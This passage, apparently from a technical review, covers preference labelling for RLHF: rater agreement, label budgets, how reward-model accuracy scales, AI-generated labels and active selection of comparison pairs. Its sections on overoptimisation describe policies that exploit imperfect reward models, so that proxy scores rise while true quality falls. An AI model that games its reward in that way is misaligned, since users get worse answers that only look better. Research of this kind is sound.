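The previous section's formula for lopsided and even pairs already accounts for the randomness in Bradley–Terry choices, which also lowers agreement. Multiplying the formula's label counts by 2.2 would therefore count that randomness twice.

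The same reasoning shows why a reward model can match individual raters' choices more often than raters agree with each other. If errors are spread evenly at 73% agreement, a model that predicted every true preference correctly would match 84% of individual choices. If raters instead agree perfectly on some pairs and split evenly on the others, the best possible model would match only 73%. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether InstructGPT's reward models, at about 72%, were close to the limit or 12 points below it.

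### Asking a different question

A clearer question can lower the noise without more raters. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compares asking for one overall preference between two answers with asking separately about helpfulness and safety. Agreement was 61.65% for the overall question, 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. The noise multiplier falls from 4.3 for the overall question to 2.6 for helpfulness and 3.0 for safety. Each pair needs two judgements, so the total number of labels does not fall, but the developer gets two separate rewards to balance instead of one that mixes both qualities. In *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, raters agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

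Raters can also score each output alone, but the experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) agreed more when they compared pairs. The same experts did both tasks, whereas in the Mechanical Turk experiments described earlier, different people did the scoring and the comparing. Fifteen experts, five for each type of Chinese painting, scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, then compared pairs of the same paintings. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking. Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores.

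The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave only 3,750 scores, but comparisons kept their advantage when Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal numbers of each. The researchers still needed the scores, because a ranking has no fixed scale. When they removed the paintings whose agreed scores anchored the scale, the average difference between two methods of converting comparisons into scores rose from 0.16 to 0.28 points.

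Raters agree more about single items when the question is a narrow yes or no. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), two annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether to accept an output and 72% of the time on which of two outputs was better, counting a tie called by only one of them as half an agreement. Some of that difference may be due to chance. If both annotators accepted 80% of outputs, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.5. The rule-breaking judgements in *EUDAIMONIA* are better evidence because their kappa of 0.76 already allows for chance. Comparisons are suited to ranking outputs of similar quality, but raters can answer a specific yes-or-no question just as consistently, and their answers also show whether an output is acceptable.

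### Another label or another pair

A developer with money for more labels can ask a second rater about a pair already judged, or ask about a new pair. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings:

$$R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

In this formula, $r$ is the correlation between two raters' answers across items, and the reliability $R_k$ is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of $k$ raters. For balanced two-way choices, $r$ equals $2A-1$, where $A$ is the agreement rate. At 73% agreement, the reliability is 0.46 for one rater, 0.72 for the average of three, and 0.81 for the average of five. A reliability of 0.8 requires 12 raters at 63% agreement and about 30 at 56%.

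The painting experts' rankings provide a rough check of the formula. Their Kendall's W of 0.795 for comparisons corresponds to a correlation of 0.74 between two experts' rankings. From this, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.87 between the consensus of two experts and that of the other three. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.84 when they split the panel repeatedly.

For training, however, labelling new pairs is usually more useful than getting better labels on a few. If we write each choice as +1 or −1, the average of two labels on the same pair is +1 or −1 when the raters agree and 0 when they don't, so its squared size averages $A$, the agreement rate. The squared size of a single label is always 1. The signal is the same in both cases, so for learning a weak pattern across many pairs, one pair with two labels is worth $1/A$ pairs with one label. At 73% agreement that is 1.37, so the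 second label adds only 37% as much as a label on a new pair. At 63% it adds 59%. Even an unlimited number of raters on one pair would be worth no more than 2.2 single labels on different pairs at 73% agreement.

Stiennon and colleagues report that taking the most common choice of three raters, which requires three times as many labels, increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The simple noise model predicts 78% if researchers err as often as raters. This close match suggests that much of the disagreement about summaries was noise, because a majority of three would not have increased agreement if raters had been reliable on some pairs and guessing on the rest.

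The calculation assumes that new pairs are as informative and as well labelled as the old ones, which can be badly wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that 12 million additional uncurated pairs barely improved a reward model, while curated pairs improved it steadily. Repeated labels also have uses beyond training, such as finding unreliable raters and settling the reference answer for a test. *HPSv3* (2025), a model of which generated images people prefer, had 9 to 19 raters judge each image pair in much of its dataset, and its developers trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence among the raters. At 73% agreement, ten labels on one pair would be worth about two labels on separate pairs. Filtering by confidence also removes the pairs on which people's tastes differ, so the training data doesn't show those differences.

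### When raters want different things

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging when raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight, which covered 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to underspecified prompts or to style, such as length and level of detail. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words of advice and another wrote 53, and neither answer is a mistake. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. The researchers assigned these causes themselves and agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of about 0.6).

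Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained in the standard way favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority choice did not fix this. A model that predicted a range of rewards for each answer was better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

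Raters may not even have preferences to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research since the 1960s, which found that many people answer political questions at random rather than admit to having no opinion. They call such answers non-attitudes. Constructed preferences are a milder case, in which people form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Raters may also interpret a word like "helpful" differently. Repeating questions would not reveal this if each rater applied their own meaning consistently.

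The evidence comes from two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

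More consistent raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that such noise biases ratings towards "harmless" rather than cancelling out.

The examples don't show how common the problem is in ordinary comparisons. About 80% of the near-identical PRISM items that the researchers checked received scores within 15 points of each other. Scores from 0 to 100 can drift because a person uses the scale differently from day to day, and choosing between two answers avoids this. The link between consistency and severity may also be partly a product of the scale's upper limit, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

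Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Hidden Consensus*: several answers can be right at once. Asked when Malaysia became independent, a person may reasonably say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. The researchers had 20 Malaysian participants mark three responses to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses each had majority approval, so training towards a single winner would discard a response that most raters accepted.

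That percentage is weaker evidence of shared viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each verdict had been an independent draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some discarded responses reflect coherent local views. A reward model does not have to discard these responses, since it can give two equally popular answers similar scores. But it can't record that both are acceptable, because comparisons only determine scores relative to each other.

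### What pooled labels can settle

The practical reply to these criticisms is that pooled labels work. Although InstructGPT's raters disagreed with one another, they preferred its outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Anthropic's reward models for helpfulness also gave accurate probabilities for people's choices. Averages can be very stable even when individuals disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where people prefer advertisements to appear in chatbot answers, splits its labels into random halves and finds that overall preferences in the two correlate at about 0.97.

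This reply is convincing for improvements that most people notice, such as following the instruction at all, but much less so where groups want opposite things. In the earlier example, raters split 60 to 40 between shorter and longer answers. Two raters agree 52% of the time, barely more than chance, but a panel of 101 would choose the shorter answer by majority 98% of the time, which makes the verdict look almost perfectly reliable. A policy trained on that verdict would still disappoint the 40% who prefer longer answers, however many labels were collected.

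Sometimes raters' preferences can't be averaged into a single ranking. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single reward can't reproduce this cycle, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 67%. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call the resulting loss the agreement cost and prove that no scalar reward can remove it. In this example, a single reward's average logistic loss can't fall below 0.693, while a model that predicts each pair separately could reach 0.637.

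Errors that raters share are even harder to detect, because they increase agreement. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers that contained web links, even when the links did not work. More crowdworkers who also didn't check the links would have made the same choice.

Developers can measure how often raters contradict themselves by repeating a small set of questions days later, and how sensitive raters are to framing by rewording some of those questions. If developers also record who made each choice, they can test whether disagreement follows stable groups. If it does, using separate rewards for those groups or asking the user may serve people better than collecting more labels. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that repeating even a small subset of questions would help, but nobody has yet established how much of a labelling budget should go to repeats.

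## How many comparisons language models have used and what more would buy

The number of comparisons developers have collected, and what happened when they added more, are the best guide to how many a large reward model needs. Published totals run from tens of thousands to tens of millions. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). A much smaller recent set comes from *RightDiff* (2026), which trains reward models to reason about the differences between two answers before choosing one.

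| Project | Comparisons | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | 64,832 | People |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts, or 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs | People |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | About 162,000 | People |
| *Llama 2* (2023) | 1,418,091, plus about 1.5 million from public datasets | People for Meta's own data, mostly people for the rest |
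| *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) | 26 million, selected from 40 million | Mostly models, with people checking a small part |
| *RightDiff* (2026) | About 109,000 | A model, whose verdicts had to match existing labels |

These totals are not directly comparable. InstructGPT's range is wide because each of its rankings produces 6 to 36 pairs. Papers also count the same data differently. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports 92,000 comparisons for OpenAI's summary dataset and *Llama 2* reports 176,625, probably because the larger figure includes comparisons that OpenAI collected for evaluation.

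A small group of people can produce a large number of comparisons. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors, and at one stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80% of the data. OpenAI's summary comparisons, the smallest human dataset in the table, still took raters thousands of hours.

The jump to 26 million pairs came from labels that no person had made. Skywork's team put every pair that already had a human label into a first stage of about 1 million pairs, so roughly 25 million of the final 26 million never had a human label.

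### What a doubling adds to accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 added a little over three points. If the trend continued, five more points would take about 1.5 million comparisons in total. Doubling the model size added about 1.8 points and needed no extra labels.

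Disagreement among raters will eventually stop the gains from more comparisons. OpenAI's reward model with 6.7 billion parameters matched raters' choices between summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, while the raters matched each other 66.9% of the time.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers also found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Accuracy was lower when both answers in a pair had high scores. Such answers were rare in the training data and differed less from each other. The researchers therefore expected diminishing returns as the policy improved.

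Meta's reward models were still becoming more accurate after more than a million comparisons, but the final models predicted only 63.2% of choices about helpfulness and 64.5% of choices about safety. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72%, though such averages are hard to compare because they depend on how difficult the test pairs are. Meta's raters also recorded how much better the chosen answer was. The safety model predicted 94.3% of their choices when they called the answer "significantly better", but only 55.3% when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the policy.

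More data may not help with every kind of judgement. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models on data from public forums, mainly Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The effect of scaling up varied with the kind of test, and tests of subjective quality showed no trend. The researchers examined whether preferences about style, such as a liking for longer answers, could explain this. Developers may therefore be unable to improve a chatbot's tone simply by adding more data.

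### When a higher score means a worse answer

Even an accurate reward model gives some bad answers high scores. Anthropic's researchers tested their reward models on two human-written answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted not knowing, and the other was fluent but gave false figures, including a total of 270 electors instead of 538. The reward models scored the false answer much higher, perhaps because their training data contained only answers written by language models.

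Overoptimisation happens when training pushes the policy towards errors like this. Measuring it with people would take a very large number of labels, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained other reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these labels, then optimised answers against each proxy and tracked the answers' gold scores.

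They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, even while the proxy score was still rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed these curves:

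$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

$\alpha$ describes the initial benefit of optimising and $\beta$ describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. It returns to zero at twice that distance, where the chosen answers are no better than the starting policy's. The researchers picked this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

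Gao and colleagues describe several ways a proxy can be wrong. One is random error, because selecting high-scoring answers picks some that scored well by chance. If the errors and the true rewards followed bell curves of equal width, only half of any rise in the proxy score would reflect a rise in true reward. This would slow improvement but not reverse it. They think the fall in true reward comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may continue to give longer answers higher scores long after the extra length stops being useful.

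More labels raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same data gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass through four times as much data gave a much better score. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer labels to get past the 2,000-comparison threshold, but this result contradicted others inside OpenAI and may be specific to the experiment.

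A developer using human labels would probably need more than 2,000 comparisons, because human raters, unlike the gold model, don't always give the same answer to the same question. Applying the multiplier of 2.2 for raters who agree 73% of the time gives about 4,400, but this is only a rough guess. A narrower task may need fewer than 2,000. In the 2017 experiments, 1,400 computer-generated comparisons were enough to train simulated robots well.

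Human judgements show the same rise and fall. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked raters to compare their summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with heavier optimisation, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

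DPO and similar methods can overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula above for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4-judged win rates replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Even with a penalty, a developer has to decide how far to optimise, and the right distance depends on how much the reward model has learned from its data.

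### The square-root-logarithmic law

Gao and colleagues found a less regular pattern for dataset size than for the size of the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a simple law. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the largest attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

The logarithm is natural, and $K$ is measured in nats. The developer has enough labels to support more optimisation while $K$ is below $\log M$, but further optimisation can't raise the attainable gain once $K$ exceeds $\log M$.

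The law comes from a simplified picture of training. Imagine a large pool of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random share $p$ of the pool relevant. The starting policy picks relevant answers without regard to their quality, so its average reward is the mean of the curve. The trained policy can also use the results of $M$ comparisons, on pairs chosen before anyone knows the rewards or the prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain is at most

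$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof sets two separate ceilings. The first comes from the KL budget. Under the starting policy, the chosen answer's reward follows the bell curve. A standard inequality limits how much the average can rise when the policy moves by $K$ nats. For any positive number $t$, the gain is at most

$$\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The smallest value of this expression is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$.

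The second ceiling comes from the data. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the mean. Even if the comparisons gave exact rewards, the policy could do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those compared. The highest of $N$ draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. With about $2pM$ draws, this gives the second part of the formula, where the extra 1 covers cases in which none of these answers is above average.

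The gain grows slowly because very good answers are rare. About one answer in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean, about one in 32,000 is more than four, and about one in 3.5 million is more than five. Each additional standard deviation requires the developer to search through, and learn about, far more answers.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to the ceiling. Take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair once. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 answers. For a new prompt, the policy draws a random group of up to $e^K$ of the relevant ranked answers and picks the best. Picking a particular member of a group of $s$ answers, instead of a random one, uses at most $\log s$ nats, so the policy stays within its budget. For large datasets and budgets, the resulting gain is at least roughly

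$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half that of $M$, so the ceiling is at most about $\sqrt2$ times this gain when both are large. The same construction works with Bradley–Terry noise if the policy ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. The errors in that ranking become unimportant as the number of compared answers grows.

### How well the law fits

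To test the law, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of people's chatbot conversations, then paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from two prompts and the largest had 300,000 from all 1,000, so the variety of prompts grew with the number of comparisons.

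The researchers then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the value of $N$ at which best-of-$N$ gave the highest average gold score. They fitted four curves to these peaks, each with the form $a+bf(M)$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the results were:

| Assumed growth $f(M)$ | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
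| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt M$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

These results are strong evidence against growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, the fits of the last two did not differ significantly, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better with noiseless labels.

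The choice between the two curves makes little practical difference. Suppose both match the same gains at 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Increasing the dataset from 300,000 to 300 million comparisons would then add 111% of the improvement between those two points under $\log M$ and 85% under $\sqrt{\log M}$.

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it another 40% would take about 63 billion comparisons. Doubling the dataset from 300,000 adds less than 3%. Under the full formula, the exact percentage depends on how widely each comparison applies. The same 500-fold increase raises the ceiling by 37% if every answer is relevant to every prompt and by 84% if only 1% are. The measured gain also need not rise by 40%, because the fitted curves include the constant $a$.

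These experiments used no human labels. To imitate human noise, Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The pattern persisted, but this kind of noise averages out, unlike lasting differences between people's tastes. The fit does not seem to depend closely on the assumption that true rewards follow a bell curve, since they did not follow one exactly. The team selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training policies with reinforcement learning, and lists human preferences and policy training as future work.

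### How far to optimise

The law implies that the KL budget should grow as $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget leaves some of the attainable gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. A developer can use this rule to adjust an existing budget, but setting the first one requires an estimate of $p$, which there is no obvious way to measure. A set of 600 comparisons would support about 6.4 nats if $p$ were 1, and 300,000 would support about 12.6.

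The experiments were not designed to test this rule. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to only about 8 nats, so the search could not have reached a budget of 12.6 nats. The formula also describes the most that any policy could gain, which levels off when the data run out, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold score fell because their policies followed imperfect proxies past that point.

Developers can find the turning point by asking people to compare outputs from several stages of training, as OpenAI did with its summaries. A few hundred comparisons at each stage may be more useful than the same number added to a training set of hundreds of thousands, where they would hardly change the reward model. If the best stage comes early, developers can stop there or collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers.

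Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, observed diminishing returns when they trained policies. They collected more than 200,000 prompts, trained language models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, and mostly measured reasoning. The reward rose steadily through training, but performance on most reasoning tests improved quickly and then almost stopped improving. Generating four answers per prompt during training was clearly better than generating one, but generating 16 added little more. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average score on five tests rose from 50.7 before RLHF to 53.5 with four answers and 53.6 with 16.

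Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model. The average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9 for the one with 200 billion. Gao and colleagues had also found smaller gains for larger policies, although their larger policies did not overoptimise sooner. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models are limiting further progress. A larger reward model helped with reasoning but did worse on a test of general chat quality, perhaps because it had fitted noise in the preference data.

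Their reward models kept improving with more data. The team used 11,000 maths questions and varied both the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. For datasets of the same size, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. The labels recorded whether each solution was correct, so this is not direct evidence about human preferences, but it agrees with the earlier calculation that a label on a new pair is usually worth more than a second label on an old one.

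Extra prompts for training the policy are distinct from extra comparisons for training the reward model, and they can reduce performance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance dropped noticeably when the share of newly collected training prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The researchers suggest that good prompts are scarce. Hou and colleagues recommend as much varied data as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of high-quality prompts for the policy.

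### Better labels instead of more

The law and the accuracy trends describe the effect of adding more data of the same quality. Pooling public datasets does not guarantee equal quality, and in *Skywork-Reward-V2* only curated pairs brought steady gains. People take part only in the first of Skywork's two curation stages.

The first stage starts with a small set of pairs from public datasets. For each pair, a language model describes the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good answer should do. Human annotators then check the preference label. They may use search engines, run code and consult other language models, but must make the final decision themselves. Skywork tests its reward model on this human-checked "gold" set and trains it on a separate "silver" set labelled by language models.

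The system then looks for more pairs like those the reward model finds difficult. When the model gets a gold pair wrong, the system retrieves up to eight similar pairs whose existing labels the annotators have not checked. When the model gets a pair right with confidence $q$, the system retrieves $8(1-q)$ pairs, rounded up. For a correct prediction, that means four pairs at 60% confidence and one pair at 90%. Several language models then label the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their instructions, and the system combines their answers. Skywork repeated this process eight times and accumulated about 1 million pairs.

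The second stage covers tens of millions of other pairs. If the best reward model from the first stage agrees with a pair's existing label, the pair needs no new one. Otherwise, language models judge the pair again, using human-checked examples as before. Skywork also trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked labels and used it to filter the data. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without needing a new label.

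The final model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Most of the 26 million pairs may have contributed little to that lead. In a preliminary version, training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of a dataset of 16 million, was enough to beat the earlier record. Some discarded pairs had their labels the wrong way round, and adding a selection of them with the labels reversed raised the final average to 88.6.

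Skywork tested parts of its method separately during the first round. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Also showing the models similar human-checked examples raised it by a further 0.9 points. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points.

A second experiment suggests that the benefit came largely from how the annotators worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Adding descriptions of the task and of a good answer raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search and other tools, raised it to 3.2. Each group of labels covered different pairs, and reward models trained on those groups differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labels is therefore hard to distinguish from no gain, but the 3.2-point gain from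 the full procedure is much larger than the earlier 0.6-point difference.

So knowing that a human made a label is not enough to judge its quality. A rater who checks facts and runs the code may take much longer over each pair, but can catch errors that a quick reader would miss. For questions with checkable answers, a developer may gain more by paying for that time than by buying more quick judgments. The reward-model tests do not prove that the resulting policies would be better, since higher scores on one popular test often did not mean higher scores even on other reward-model tests.

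### Labels without human raters

AI systems can supply training labels far more cheaply than people. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a language model scores each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions, and these scores are used to choose which of two answers counts as preferred. The project's stated aim is to make large experiments affordable without fully replacing human judgement.

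Training on AI-labelled data can work. In the same study, a reward model trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs, which were also produced automatically, scored 0.585 on a standard test, up from 0.290 before training. A policy trained on those pairs with DPO improved from 0.506 to 0.543 on average across four tests. These gains are evidence of what AI labels can add to a model that has had little preference training, but not of how the same number of human labels would have compared.

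AI feedback can also add information to existing labels. For *RightDiff*, a model with 397 billion parameters first lists the important differences between two answers. Then, without seeing the answers, it writes criteria for judging them, and applies those criteria to choose one. The researchers discarded cases where the choice contradicted the dataset's label or a quotation did not appear in the answer. The model mainly replaces human effort in writing explanations. The labels come from earlier datasets, one of which combined automatic rules with human checks.

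That filter removes many of the model's mistakes, but it also removes pairs where the model was right and the original label was wrong. Skywork's reversed labels suggest that such pairs are worth finding.

For code and maths, developers can sometimes create labels they know in advance to be correct. Such labels cost little and are reliable, but only within their subject. In one dataset, *RightDiff* pairs working programs with copies containing inserted bugs, and removes clues such as comments about errors so that a reward model cannot find the right answer from style. Hou and colleagues labelled individual steps in maths solutions by generating many continuations from each step and checking how often they reached the correct answer. Reward models trained on these labels were better at choosing maths solutions, but the advantage was inconsistent on science and programming tests.

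AI labels are weakest as a substitute for a particular group's preferences. Meta had GPT-4 predict, without examples, which answer Meta's raters had preferred. GPT-4 was right 58.6% of the time for helpfulness and 58.1% for safety, while Meta's own reward models reached 63.2% and 64.5%. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, but a general model may still lack information about how one organisation wants to balance, say, caution against a complete answer. Skywork's gain from adding human-checked examples suggests that a modest number of human labels can supply some of this information.

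Using one model for every label also repeats that model's biases throughout the data. If it favours long answers, training on a million of its labels will reinforce that preference more than training on a thousand would. Skywork combined the answers of several models to reduce this problem, but models can share a bias, which only labels from another source, such as people or a reliable automatic check, can reveal.

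Small models could make AI labels cheaper still. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) argues for using weak models as annotators when they are confident. Part of its evidence comes from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,000 preferences inferred from Reddit votes. A comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than another but still got a higher score. In this part of the evaluation, another model, SteamSHP, judges the trained policies.

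A good result from that judge may not carry over to other uses. When Meta tested a SteamSHP model, it predicted 75.7% of the preferences in the Reddit data but only 52.8% of Meta's own helpfulness labels. On Anthropic's harmlessness data it was right 34.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A developer who trains a chatbot on a weak model's confident labels would therefore need new comparisons from the chatbot's intended users to find out whether the chatbot had improved.

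## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A developer who depends on comparisons from a chatbot's intended users may get only a few thousand, so it matters which pairs of answers they see. The simplest approach is to show a rater two answers written by the policy. Active learning instead picks the comparisons expected to be most informative. Reported reductions in the number of comparisons needed range from almost none to a factor of ten, and most of the evidence comes from simulated raters.

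### Why most random pairs teach little

In a random pair, one answer may be so much better that the outcome is obvious in advance. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare this to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

The two answers may also be nearly identical. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Two of the model's sixteen answers were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater would have little reason to prefer either, and the choice would teach the reward model almost nothing about other answers. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral." would show which reading of the comment people prefer.

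Both problems appear in the formula for Fisher information. If the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi$, each comparison adds

$$p(1-p)\,(\phi_A-\phi_B)(\phi_A-\phi_B)^\top$$

to the information about the weights. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the outcome is predictable, and the rest is small when the answers have similar features. A good pair needs an uncertain outcome and a real difference in content, which pull against each other. Suppose two answers differ by $\Delta$ in a single feature whose weight is 1. The information about that weight is $\Delta^2 p(1-p)$, which is largest when $\Delta$ is about 2.4 and raters choose the better answer 92% of the time. At $\Delta=0$ the outcome is as uncertain as possible, but the choice contains no information about the weight.

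A prediction of 50% may also mean either that raters are split or that the reward model hasn't learned enough to predict their choice. Developers can distinguish these cases with an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random weights. If every member predicts 50%, the rater's choice gives no evidence about which member is right. If half of them predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the choice provides about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. The variance of the predictions is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, so developers can use it to gauge how informative a comparison would be.

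### Asking where reward models disagree

Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to choose comparisons in 2017, but this worsened performance on some tasks (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*). Much depends on how a method uses the disagreement to choose pairs.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, compared several rules for choosing which two answers to compare. A small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and each rule picked two of them. A simulator built on the larger Gemini Pro then chose between the two. One rule, infomax, picked the pair on which an ensemble of ten reward models disagreed most. Another, double Thompson sampling, drew one of the reward models at random and took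 its top-scoring answer, then kept drawing models until one had a different top answer, which completed the pair.

Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to perform as well as random pairs did with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest this was because it kept refining the scores of answers already shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling avoids much of this because it normally compares only answers that at least one ensemble member ranks top.

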